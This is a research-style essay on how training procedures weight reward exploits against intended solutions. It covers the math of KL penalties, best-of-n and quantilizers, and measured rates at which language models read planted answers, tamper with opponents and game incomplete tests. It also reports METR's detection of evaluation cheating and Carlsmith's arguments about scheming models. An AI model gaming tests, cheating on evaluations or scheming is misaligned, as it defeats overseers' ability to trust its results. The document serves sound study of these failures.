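*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) extends the theory of parameter-space volume from labeled examples to rewards. It measures a policy's complexity by its *local learning coefficient*, $\lambda$. The volume of nearby parameter settings whose performance is within $c$ of the policy's own shrinks roughly as $c^\lambda$ when $c$ gets small. Making $c$ ten times smaller shrinks the volume by a factor of 100,000 when $\lambda=5$ and by a factor of 10 billion when $\lambda=10$. Policies with a small $\lambda$ have a larger volume of these settings around them and count as simpler.

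The *regret* of a policy is the gap between its expected reward and the best possible one. After $n$ episodes, the theory favors the region of parameter space with the lowest value of

$$n\times\text{regret}+\lambda\log n.$$

Early on, a simple policy can outweigh a more complex one that has less regret. The first term grows faster than the second, so the more complex policy eventually has more weight.

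Elliott and colleagues saw this sequence when they trained an agent to find cheese in a gridworld. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, its regret fell sharply and its estimated complexity rose.

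Heading for the corner is a shortcut that costs reward whenever the cheese is somewhere else, so further training removes it. An exploit with the highest possible score has no regret. If the intended solution has none either, the first term is zero for both, and their relative probability depends mainly on complexity. The exploit odds then change roughly as

$$n^{\lambda_I-\lambda_E},$$

where $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_E$ belong to the intended solution and the exploit. If the exploit's coefficient is lower by 1/2, this factor is 100 after 10,000 episodes. If the intended solution's is lower by 1/2, it is 1/100. More training of this kind strengthens whichever preference the network's design already has.

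Other recent work adds a preference for simplicity during training. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) trains agents to produce action sequences that are easier to predict. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalizes complex functions and reports better generalization in reinforcement learning and in image and text classification. Neither result shows how strongly an ordinary policy network favors simple behavior.

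### Why image and Boolean results may not carry over

In the image and Boolean experiments, the labels are what the designer wants, so the volume of networks that generalize to new examples is the volume of intended solutions. When the score is faulty, exploits can generalize too, so a large volume of networks that generalize could consist mostly of exploits.

A bias toward simplicity also helps only if the intended solution is fairly simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues' Boolean network generalized poorly when the target was a complex function. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that the bias of a common type of neuron is close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for several other kinds of task, including ones where networks tend to learn shortcuts. If an exploit is simpler than the intended solution, this bias would raise the exploit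 share.

More training data may not correct this. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) shows that larger training sets can push a network away from trivial shortcuts by ruling them out. But extra data rule out a shortcut only if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. More situations of the same kind won't rule out an exploit that gets the maximum score in every training situation.

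Policies also differ from classifiers in that their actions affect which inputs they receive. An image classifier is tested on every image in the test set, but an agent may never visit some squares. Policies that differ only on those squares produce the same run, so their weights all count toward that run. A complex function can therefore produce a very simple run, and measuring how much a network favors simple functions doesn't show how much it favors simple runs.

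## Weighting behaviors by what the search reaches

A training procedure also puts a weight on every behavior. Suppose we fix the score, the starting point, the update rule and the stopping time, and then run the procedure many times with fresh randomness. Some fraction of the runs will end in each behavior, and over many runs that fraction settles to a probability:

$$\mu_{\text{search}}(B)=P(\text{the run ends in a behavior in } B).$$

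Anyone who wants to predict the result of training needs this measure, but it is different for every procedure, and usually the only way to find it is to run the procedure. The ten-move game is simple enough that we can work out the measure by hand. Ten B's is still the intended solution, any string that starts with AAA is an exploit, and both score 10.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent changes a parameter in small steps, always in the direction that raises the expected score. If the policy plays B with the same probability $p$ at every move, the expected score is $10[(1-p)^3+p^{10}]$, and its slope is

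$$10\left[10p^9-3(1-p)^2\right].$$

The slope changes sign near $p=0.68$, where the policy scores only 0.54 on average. Small steps lead down to $p=0$ and the loop from any start below that point, and up to $p=1$ and the intended route from any start above it. A run that starts at $p=0.5$ therefore always ends in the exploit, as do 68% of runs if we draw the start uniformly between 0 and 1. Without any training, the same uniform distribution over $p$ gave an exploit share of 73%.

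Networks usually compute $p$ from a number $z$ that starts close to zero, as $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, rather than starting from an even spread over $p$. Runs that start below $z=0.75$ end in the loop. If the starting $z$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, that is 93% of runs, and with a standard deviation of 0.1 it is practically all of them.

Gradient ascent follows the slope at the current policy, so it can move toward the less common kind of high-scoring game. At $p=0.69$, loops make up 55% of the high-scoring games, but the policy still climbs to ten B's, because a small increase in $p$ adds more to $p^{10}$ than it takes from $(1-p)^3$. Even if the intended route scored 100 instead of 10, the dividing point would only move from 0.68 to 0.56, and a policy that starts at $p=0.5$ would still end in the loop, with a tenth of the score it could have had.

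Real training has to estimate the slope from sampled games, which makes the exploit even harder to escape. At $p=0.5$, one game in eight enters the loop and one in 1,024 completes the intended route. Similarly, Çağatan and Zhao's boat-race models found the shuttle at once and never sampled a full lap.

The update rule also affects which behavior the agent ends up with. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* describes an agent that gets a reward of 10 for eating pizza and 100 for wireheading, which means seizing control of its own reward signal. The agent starts out wireheading 99% of the time. Under the proposed update rule, each action can receive only a finite amount of reinforcement, and the agent does not collapse onto wireheading even after trying it.

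### Keeping the best of several samples

*Best-of-n* sampling involves no training. We draw $n$ behaviors from a starting policy $\pi_0$, score them, and keep the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

If exploits and intended solutions share the top score, this procedure reproduces the exploit share among the starting policy's top-scoring samples. Each of these samples is an independent draw from $\pi_0$ conditioned on scoring 10, so picking one at random gives the same distribution as a single such draw. The exploit share is 0.02% with $p=0.95$ and 99.2% with $p=0.5$, whether we draw ten samples or ten million. A larger $n$ only makes it more likely that some sample reaches the top score.

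This changes if exploits score higher, at 11 points, because a single exploit among the samples then wins. The policy with $p=0.95$ enters the loop in one game out of 8,000, so best-of-100 selects an exploit about 1% of the time and best-of-10,000 about 71% of the time.

Belrose and Pope describe a system of this kind in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A hospital asks a language model for $N$ operation plans, and a classifier picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They compare the classifier to a Bayesian update on the model's prior over plans. For very large $N$, they expect plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect plans to hack the server or blackmail the hospital, because a classifier trained on past medical plans wouldn't give those plans extreme scores. Both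 kinds of plan are exploits, but on their account the classifier would pick only the first kind, because the model sometimes proposes such plans and they score high enough.

### Penalizing departures from the starting policy

Developers often fine-tune language models with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then maximizes

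$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)\;-\;\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

where $r(x)$ is the score of behavior $x$ and $\beta$ sets the price of departing from $\pi_0$.

To find the best policy, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does, we add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the probabilities total 1 and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(x)$ to zero:

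$$r(x)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

Solving for $\pi(x)$ gives

$$\pi^*(x)\propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}.$$

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work on control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and says the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it.

If all exploits score $r_E$ and all intended solutions score $r_I$, the exploit odds are

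$$\frac{\pi^*(E)}{\pi^*(I)}=\frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(I)}\times e^{(r_E-r_I)/\beta}.$$

The first factor is the ratio of the weights under the starting policy $\pi_0$, which equals the ratio of counts when $\pi_0$ is uniform.

Suppose the starting policy produces the exploit 200 times less often than the intended solution. If both get the same score, the second factor is 1 and the exploit stays 200 times rarer, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the exploit scores one point more and $\beta=0.1$, the second factor is $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$, and the exploit becomes about 110 times more common than the intended solution.

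The two effects cancel when the score gap equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the starting odds. With $\beta=0.1$, that gap is 0.53 points for odds of 200 to 1 and only 1.4 points for odds of a million to 1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tests this break-even point in a small simulation. One answer had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1 but was about seven times rarer in the starting policy. By the formula, the preference should switch at $\beta\approx0.132$, and the trained policy's preference did switch between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$.

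They describe $\beta=0.001$ as a commonly used value. At that setting, a score gap of 0.0053 points cancels odds of 200 to 1, so the starting policy matters little unless the scores are equal or almost equal. But equal scores are common, because a program typically gets 1 if it passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. A program that games the tests therefore ties with one that solves the problem.

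An exploit that has zero probability under the starting policy gets no weight at any positive $\beta$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the starting policy supports. This protects less than it might seem to, because ordinary language models give almost every string at least a tiny probability.

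The formula also assumes that training can reach any distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a network can't represent the ideal distribution and $\beta$ is small, training tends to collapse onto one or a few valid outputs. For the single-parameter policy starting at $p=0.69$, the ideal distribution at small $\beta$ is a mixture of 55% exploits and 45% intended solutions. No single value of $p$ produces that mixture with a high score, so the policy has to settle near one end of the range of $p$.

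### Ties without the penalty

Without the penalty, training can turn a small lead into a large one even when the scores are equal. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study an idealized learner that has one adjustable number for each possible outcome and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. If outcomes $i$ and $j$ have probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, they show that

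$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the reward of $i$ minus the learner's current average. With equal rewards, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the same, and they stay positive as long as the learner sometimes fails. The more probable outcome therefore keeps gaining on the other.

Suppose a policy starts with a 30% chance of the exploit, a 20% chance of the intended solution and a 50% chance of scoring nothing. The exploit share is 60%, and neither best-of-n nor the ideal KL-penalized policy would change it. Under the equation above, however, the share rises to 83% by the time failures are down to 1%, and to 97% by the time they are down to 0.01%. It keeps rising as failures disappear, but more slowly.

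This result depends on what the learner treats as one outcome. Suppose 128 exploits share the 30% evenly, each with its own adjustable number. The intended solution is then the most probable single outcome, and the exploit share *falls* from 60% to 17% by the time failures are down to 1%. Splitting and merging behaviors earlier changed only the count, but here the split is part of the learner's design and changes the behavior that training produces.

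Sinha and colleagues also trained agents on a two-dimensional grid with several equally good target regions. A standard method, GRPO, put most of its probability on one of them, despite a bonus for varied behavior. To correct this, they divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads the ideal learner to choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different correction that gives all outputs above a score threshold the same probability.

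Both remedies are meant to increase diversity, which is desirable when the score is sound. But in the ten-move game, they bring back the equal weighting of strings. If every high-scoring string is equally likely, the exploit share is 99.2%, even if the starting policy almost always took the intended route.

### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* is a method in which a chosen starting distribution controls the result. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem it addresses with an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

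A $q$-quantilizer ranks actions by score, takes the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution $D$, and picks at random from that part according to $D$. With $q=0.1$ and human demonstrations as the base, it imitates a random action from the best-scoring tenth of what people do. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the key property, which is that no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was:

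$$Q(a)\le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

If human traders would cause a crash once in a million trades, a 0.1-quantilizer that copies them causes one at most once in 100,000. More generally, if the hidden costs of actions are never negative and average $k$ under the base distribution, the quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most $k/q$. *explained simply quantilizers* considers the companion theorem more important. Roughly, if we know only a limit on the average hidden cost under the base distribution, no other method can guarantee a better result. It also notes that best-of-n is simpler and works almost as well.

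The table compares the exploit shares these procedures produce in the ten-move game when each starts from the policy with $p=0.95$. The KL row assumes that training reaches the ideal distribution, and the last row uses GX-Chen and colleagues' correction with a threshold of 10.

| Procedure | Exploits score 10 | Exploits score 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no selection | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Gradient ascent on $p$ | 0% | 0% |
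| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Best of 10 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Best of 10,000 | 0.02% | 71% |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.02% | 82% |
| Equal probability above the threshold | 99.2% | 99.2% |

Gradient ascent is unaffected by the extra point because it only searches close to the current policy. The quantilizer's protection comes entirely from the base distribution. With fair coin flips as the base, 12.6% of strings score 10 or more, so the top tenth are all high scorers, and the exploit share is at least 99.2%.

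Carey tested quantilizers on three games with faulty scores. In the first, an agent that should drive a car over a hill got points for being far to the right, and a standard reinforcement learner stayed on the right-hand slope. In the second, a one-legged robot got points for leaning forward, and the learner fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the learner trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers, trained on selected human games, had better true scores than the reinforcement learners in all three.

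The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the human games. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the robot task, with $q=0.01$, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Pinball was the only one of the three tasks that met the conditions for the guarantee. Carey also notes two sources of error that the theory doesn't cover. The quantilizer has only a sample of the base distribution, and it learns to copy the selected part imperfectly.

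### Evolution and the arrival of the frequent

Evolution searches by mutation and selection, and mutation produces some outcomes far more often than others. Biologists describe this with a map from *genotypes*, the inherited sequences, to *phenotypes*, the traits that selection acts on. As with the map from a neural network's parameters to its functions, a large majority of genotypes typically map to a small minority of phenotypes. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) lists a strong bias toward simple phenotypes among the common features of genotype-phenotype maps.

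Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, measured the effect on search with short strands of RNA, a molecule that folds into a shape determined by its sequence. There are about $1.1\times10^{12}$ sequences of 20 letters, and they fold into 11,219 shapes. For a population of $N$ strands of length $L$, with a mutation rate of $\mu$ per letter, the median time to discover a new shape is roughly

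$$T\approx\frac{\ln 2}{N L \mu\,\phi},$$

where $\phi$ is the chance that a mutation from the current shape gives the new one. A shape that is a thousand times less accessible takes about a thousand times longer to appear.

In one simulation, the population found the most accessible shapes in around 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42% of the shapes one mutation away from its starting shape were still undiscovered. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding all of them would take more than $10^{13}$ generations.

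They then set up a race between two improvements on the current shape. Mutation reached the first about 45 times as often as the second. Mutants with a small fitness advantage $s$ usually die out by chance, and in a standard approximation they take over the population with probability of about $2s$. The odds of the two outcomes are therefore roughly

$$\frac{\phi_1 s_1}{\phi_2 s_2},$$

so the second shape needs about 45 times the advantage to have an even chance. In the simulations, the more accessible shape was much more likely to take over, even when the other was much fitter. Higher mutation rates helped the population discover the rarer shape at least once.

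This formula also multiplies a starting weight by an effect of the score, but fitness enters it linearly. In the KL formula, the score enters exponentially, so a modest gap in score can outweigh a million-to-one difference in starting weight. The results of a search that works like these RNA populations would depend much more on what mutation produces most often.

The accessible shapes aren't always the ones with the most genotypes. In the 20-letter simulation, the starting shape had no single-mutation link to 2,580 of the others, including some fairly common ones. Weighting by number of genotypes, or by volume in parameter space, wouldn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on where the search begins.

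Schaper and Louis's calculation also applies to evolved exploits, although they did not sort shapes into exploits and intended solutions. Carey mentions simulated creatures that evolved to move fast by growing large legs and falling over. If mutations that lengthen a leg are much more common than mutations that produce a working gait, creatures that fall over will probably evolve first. How much this matters in practice is uncertain. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) cautions that in more complex cases it may be hard to estimate whether frequency or fitness will decide the outcome.

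### Why capability changes the measure

A more capable agent can carry out behaviors that a weaker one can't, so the two can have different exploit shares on the same task. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the first systematic experiments on this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents on hand-written faulty rewards for traffic control, COVID policy, blood glucose control and the video game Riverraid, and varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The five cases of reward hacking in nine settings that Skalse and colleagues cite come from this work.

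In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The designers want short average commutes, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and never merged, so the many cars on the highway kept their speed, but the passengers in the stopped car never finished their commute.

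The true reward fell sharply at the size where the behavior changed. Pan and colleagues call such a change a *phase transition* and found four, three in traffic and one in the COVID task. In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many signs of infection were visible. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but the reward used in training left out the political cost of acting so soon.

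They define an agent's optimization power as the effective search space of policies available to it, which depends on its size, training time, actions and observations. Expanding that space can have an abrupt effect, as a variant of the ten-move game shows. Suppose the only exploit is the alternating string ABABABABAB, which scores 11. A network with one parameter for all moves can play only ten A's or ten B's, so its exploit share is zero and a search for the highest score finds the intended solution. If we give the network a separate parameter for each move, it can also play the alternating string, and the same search always ends in the exploit. The scores and the number of exploits among the 1,024 strings are the same for both networks.

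Testing the score on weak agents can miss this. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the games each agent played. The correlation was lower late in training than early, though it stayed positive in almost every setting, including ones with reward hacking. A designer who saw only early games would have judged the proxy by a distribution in which exploits had little weight.

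More capability doesn't always favor exploits. In Riverraid, the agent earned the faulty reward by keeping a plane in the air while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better, so they survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised both rewards. Some agents did find an exploit, a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running.

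## How often exploits appear in measured runs

Researchers have collected many anecdotes about exploits, such as a plane that earns reward by hanging still at the start of a level. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) gathers fact-checked, first-hand accounts from people whose evolving programs exposed unknown bugs or subverted their intentions. Together with the list by Krakovna and colleagues, it shows that exploits occur under very different kinds of search and often surprise the people who designed the score.

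Such lists have no denominator, and their numerators are unreliable because an exploit is included only if someone noticed it and thought it worth reporting. Dull exploits, such as padding an answer to please a grader, are probably missing. Each exploit is also listed once however often it occurs, so the lagoon in CoastRunners is one entry whether one training run in a thousand ends there or all of them do.

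Several studies from 2026 also recorded the runs without exploits, so they do have denominators.

### Rates by model and game

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* plants exploits in text games so a program can flag each one. Its main comparison covers 12 language models and 21 games, with five trajectories for each pairing of model and game. Each trajectory consists of three plays of the game. The table gives the percentage of trajectories with at least one exploit for five of the models, and the average across all 12.

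| Model | Reads a hidden solution | Uses a bug in the game | Reads the opponent's instructions | Alters the opponent's input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |
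| All 12 models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 17.2% |

The overall average of 17.2% gives each kind of exploit a quarter of the weight, and the models would rank differently under other weights. Gemini has the lowest rate of all 12 models for bugs and the highest for altering the opponent's input. The samples are also small. Gemini's 8% for bugs is two trajectories out of 25, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 26%.

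In the word-guessing game Wordle, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the solution from the planted file in every trajectory when the prompt told them where it was, and in none when they had to find it themselves. Most models exploited more when the game was harder, for example when they had fewer guesses. Forbidding exploits lowered the rates, but not to zero. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference, though Claude and Gemini exploited less under that kind of pressure.

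In another experiment, three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the planted solution, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. The exploit rate therefore depends on whether we count trajectories or games. If a model finds the planted solution in the eighth game and uses it in the last three, its rate is 100% per trajectory but 30% per game, and a test that stopped after three games would have measured zero. Ten games with a shared memory also provide much less evidence than ten independent games.

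The published figures allow a rough upper limit on one exploit share. In the games with a hidden solution, Grok read it in 56.3% of trajectories, and it won 66% of the games in which it didn't exploit anything. Even if it had exploited and won every game in the flagged trajectories, exploits would account for about

$$\frac{0.563}{0.563+0.437\times0.66}=66\%$$

of its wins. The true share is probably lower, because a model can exploit one game in a trajectory and play the others fairly. For GPT-5.4 the share is zero in these games, since it never opened the file. The program flags every reading of the file, though, including any by a model that was only looking around.

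### Rates after training on a faulty score

Those models had not been trained on the games they played. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes as the score. They checked the programs against a complete set of tests not used in training. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

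By the end of training, the hack rate was 8% for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families all ended between 45% and 50%, which suggests that the result isn't peculiar to one family. But all the models faced the same loopholes and had the same training budget, so we can't assume that models of this size would have similar hack rates on other tasks.

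For the 14-billion-parameter model, we can estimate the exploit share itself. At the end of training, about 86% of its programs passed the incomplete tests and 12% passed the complete ones. If passing means scoring at least 80% on either set of tests, hacks were 65% of all programs and 76% (65/86) of the high-scoring ones. Another 9% of all programs passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones, and Beigi and colleagues classify these as honest but narrow solutions. A designer who wanted working programs would call them exploits too, which raises the exploit share of high-scoring programs to 86% (74/86).

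These shares also depend on when training stops. Around step 100, 49% of the model's programs passed the complete tests, and sustained hacking didn't begin until about step 164.

At step 180, when the hack rate was about 40%, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies on different scores. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the copy switched to the third, and 60 steps later it was using that loophole in 49% to 61% of its programs, depending on which one they had left open. When they switched to the complete tests, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. They then brought back the faulty tests, and the rate climbed past 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 for the original model.

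Just before the faulty tests came back, that copy had a hack rate of 3%. The figure was accurate for the score the model was training on at the time, but it would have been a poor guide to what the model did next. Beigi and colleagues got better forecasts by showing the model existing hacks and asking whether each one solved the task, whether incomplete tests would accept it, and why. Among versions of the model with hack rates below 5%, those that did worst on these questions had a hack rate of 5% twenty steps later, compared with 37% for those that did best.

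### The same loophole in many training runs

The 325 runs that Deng and colleagues assembled give an idea of how much the hack rate can vary on the same task. They cover 33 training recipes, two sizes of Qwen3 model, and two loopholes in a pool of LeetCode problems. The starting hack rate didn't determine when hacks reached half of the sampled answers.

Chance had a large effect on when hacking took over. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes ten times with different random seeds, then compared five of the runs with the other five. The median step at which hacking took over differed by 24% on average between the two groups, and by 45% for one recipe. They also fitted a simulator to ten runs of the smaller model. Its predictions for the larger model's runs were off by 11% on average.

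The order of the problems also mattered. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orderings expected to delay hacking. In real training, hacking became dominant 97% later on average with these than with four ordinary orderings. One ordinary ordering put the easiest problems first, a common practice, and hacking became dominant earlier with it than with many of the others. They suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems until late in training, when correct answers are rarer and compete less with the hacks.

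The seed and the order of the problems affect how often the model writes programs that exploit a loophole at, say, step 100, even though they don't change which possible programs would exploit it. The rate from one run therefore can't be taken as the rate for the task as a whole.

The exploit rate also depends on how answers are labeled. For one loophole, an answer counts as a hack if it tampers with how the program is checked, even if the tampering fails or the program is correct. For the other, a program counts as a hack only if it passes all the visible examples and fails every hidden test. A program that passes the examples and half of the hidden tests is labeled "other", although it earned the full reward. An exploit share computed from these labels would include some working programs and leave out some broken ones with top scores.

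### Which loophole training finds

If a score has several loopholes, the starting policy may help to predict which one training exploits first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this on mathematics problems with a language model as the judge. The judge compares each answer with a reference answer, but it sometimes accepts text that contains no solution. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of such text and calculated each pattern's *exposure*,

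$$\text{exposure}=256\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, FPR (the false-positive rate) is how often the judge accepts it, and 256 is the number of answers per training step. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded answers with the pattern per step, at the starting policy's rates. Like the formula for training with a KL penalty, it multiplies a starting frequency by an effect of the score, but here the effect is linear.

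In one run, the starting policy produced one pattern in 2.13% of its answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, so its exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3. The judge accepted another pattern 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.59% of its answers, so its exposure was 1.4. During training, the policy learned to exploit the first pattern, as its higher exposure predicted, although the judge was more easily fooled by the second.

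Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers of that kind accepted by the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed up for two checks in a row. This happened in 12 of the main experiment's 36 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six, and it was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two.

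The judge's false-positive rate is still informative by itself. Lyu and colleagues measured how well exposure and the false-positive rate each separated exploited patterns from the rest in the 24 core runs, which combined four judges, two sets of problems and three seeds. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.974 and the false-positive rate 0.937. Knowing the starting policy helped most in choosing between patterns that the judge often accepted.

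| Runs | Number | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems, four core judges | 12 | 7 |
| Hard problems, three other judges | 9 | 5 |
| Easy problems, four core judges | 12 | 0 |
| Hard problems, no planted patterns | 3 | 0 |

We could say that exploitation occurred in a third of the runs, but the figure would have been higher with fewer easy problems. The training method, GRPO, draws eight answers to each problem and reinforces an answer according to how far its reward is above the group's average. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of the answers, the reinforcement for an accepted one is

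$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The more easily fooled judges accepted around 20% of answers to hard problems early in training, which gives an accepted exploit a reinforcement of 1.9. They accepted around 64% of answers to easy problems, which gives 0.7. An exploit therefore gets over two and a half times as much reinforcement on a hard problem, where it is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward.

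In the last row of the table, the untouched policy produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, far too rarely for training to exploit them within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues raised the frequencies by planting the patterns in about a quarter of the examples used to prepare the policy. In six further runs, they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure again predicted the first exploit every time. These results are good evidence about the order in which training finds loopholes when the policy already produces them occasionally. They don't measure how often an ordinary model would exploit a judge, and all the runs used one small policy with 1.5 billion parameters.

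Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In three of four runs with two planted patterns, the more frequent pattern dominated at first, but the other had replaced it by step 300. Once most answers use the first pattern, the group's average reward rises to that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can start to displace it.

Deng and colleagues saw something similar with one of their loopholes. Among programs that passed only the visible examples, those with ordinary mistakes were initially much more common than those with hardcoded outputs, but hardcoded outputs eventually dominated training. A likely reason is that they pass the examples reliably, while a mistaken program passes only by luck.

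### Counting cheating as failure or success

METR, an organization that tests the capabilities of AI models, had to decide how to score exploits when it tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup.

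Suppose a model cheats in 40% of its attempts at a task, solves it properly in 30% and fails in the other 30%. Its exploit share is 40/70, or 57%. The table shows its success rate under different ways of counting cheating attempts, next to METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the invented example | Estimated time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
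| Counts as failure | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | 70% | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. One problem is that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains why the interval is so wide.

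The 50% in the invented example leaves out attempts with cheating. It may overstate the model's ability to solve the tasks, because the model may have cheated mainly when it couldn't solve them. Counting cheating as failure may understate that ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks if cheating had been impossible.

METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, so it didn't take the 270-hour figure at face value. It also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Different instructions could therefore have changed the cheating rate and all three estimates. Even the lowest estimate assumes that METR caught all the cheating, since any successful cheat it missed would have counted as a proper solution.

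## Whether counting is evidence when no measure is given

If METR missed some of the cheating, someone who checks the same runs more closely might find it. A schemer would be harder to find, because its work in training can be exactly what the designers wanted. People who worry about schemers therefore have to argue from what training is likely to produce, and many have argued from counts.

### Two arguments for expecting schemers

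Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines a model that earns reward for getting gold coins during each training episode. It might score well because it wants the coins, something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself. These goals are all fairly specific, but a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time. Any of these would give it a reason to collect the coins if doing well in training helps it gain power later. So schemers outnumber non-schemers among the models that score well, and, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the *strict counting argument*.

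Carlsmith doubts the last step. It works if training is equally likely to select any of the high-scoring models, but schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that could affect which ones it selects. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob might prefer Mexican food. If we don't know his taste, it's tempting to spread our probability evenly over cuisines rather than over restaurants. Carlsmith says in a footnote that he uses "count" loosely, since the space of possible goals seems to be infinite and to require a measure.

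Carlsmith does give weight to the *hazy counting argument*. The argument is that there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still score well, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to think that training won't select one. He calls this unprincipled and informal. The count still plays a part in it, because he wouldn't take seriously the possibility of an AI that performs well to get its developers a raise, which is only one goal among many. Overall, he puts the probability of a schemer at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that understands its own situation.

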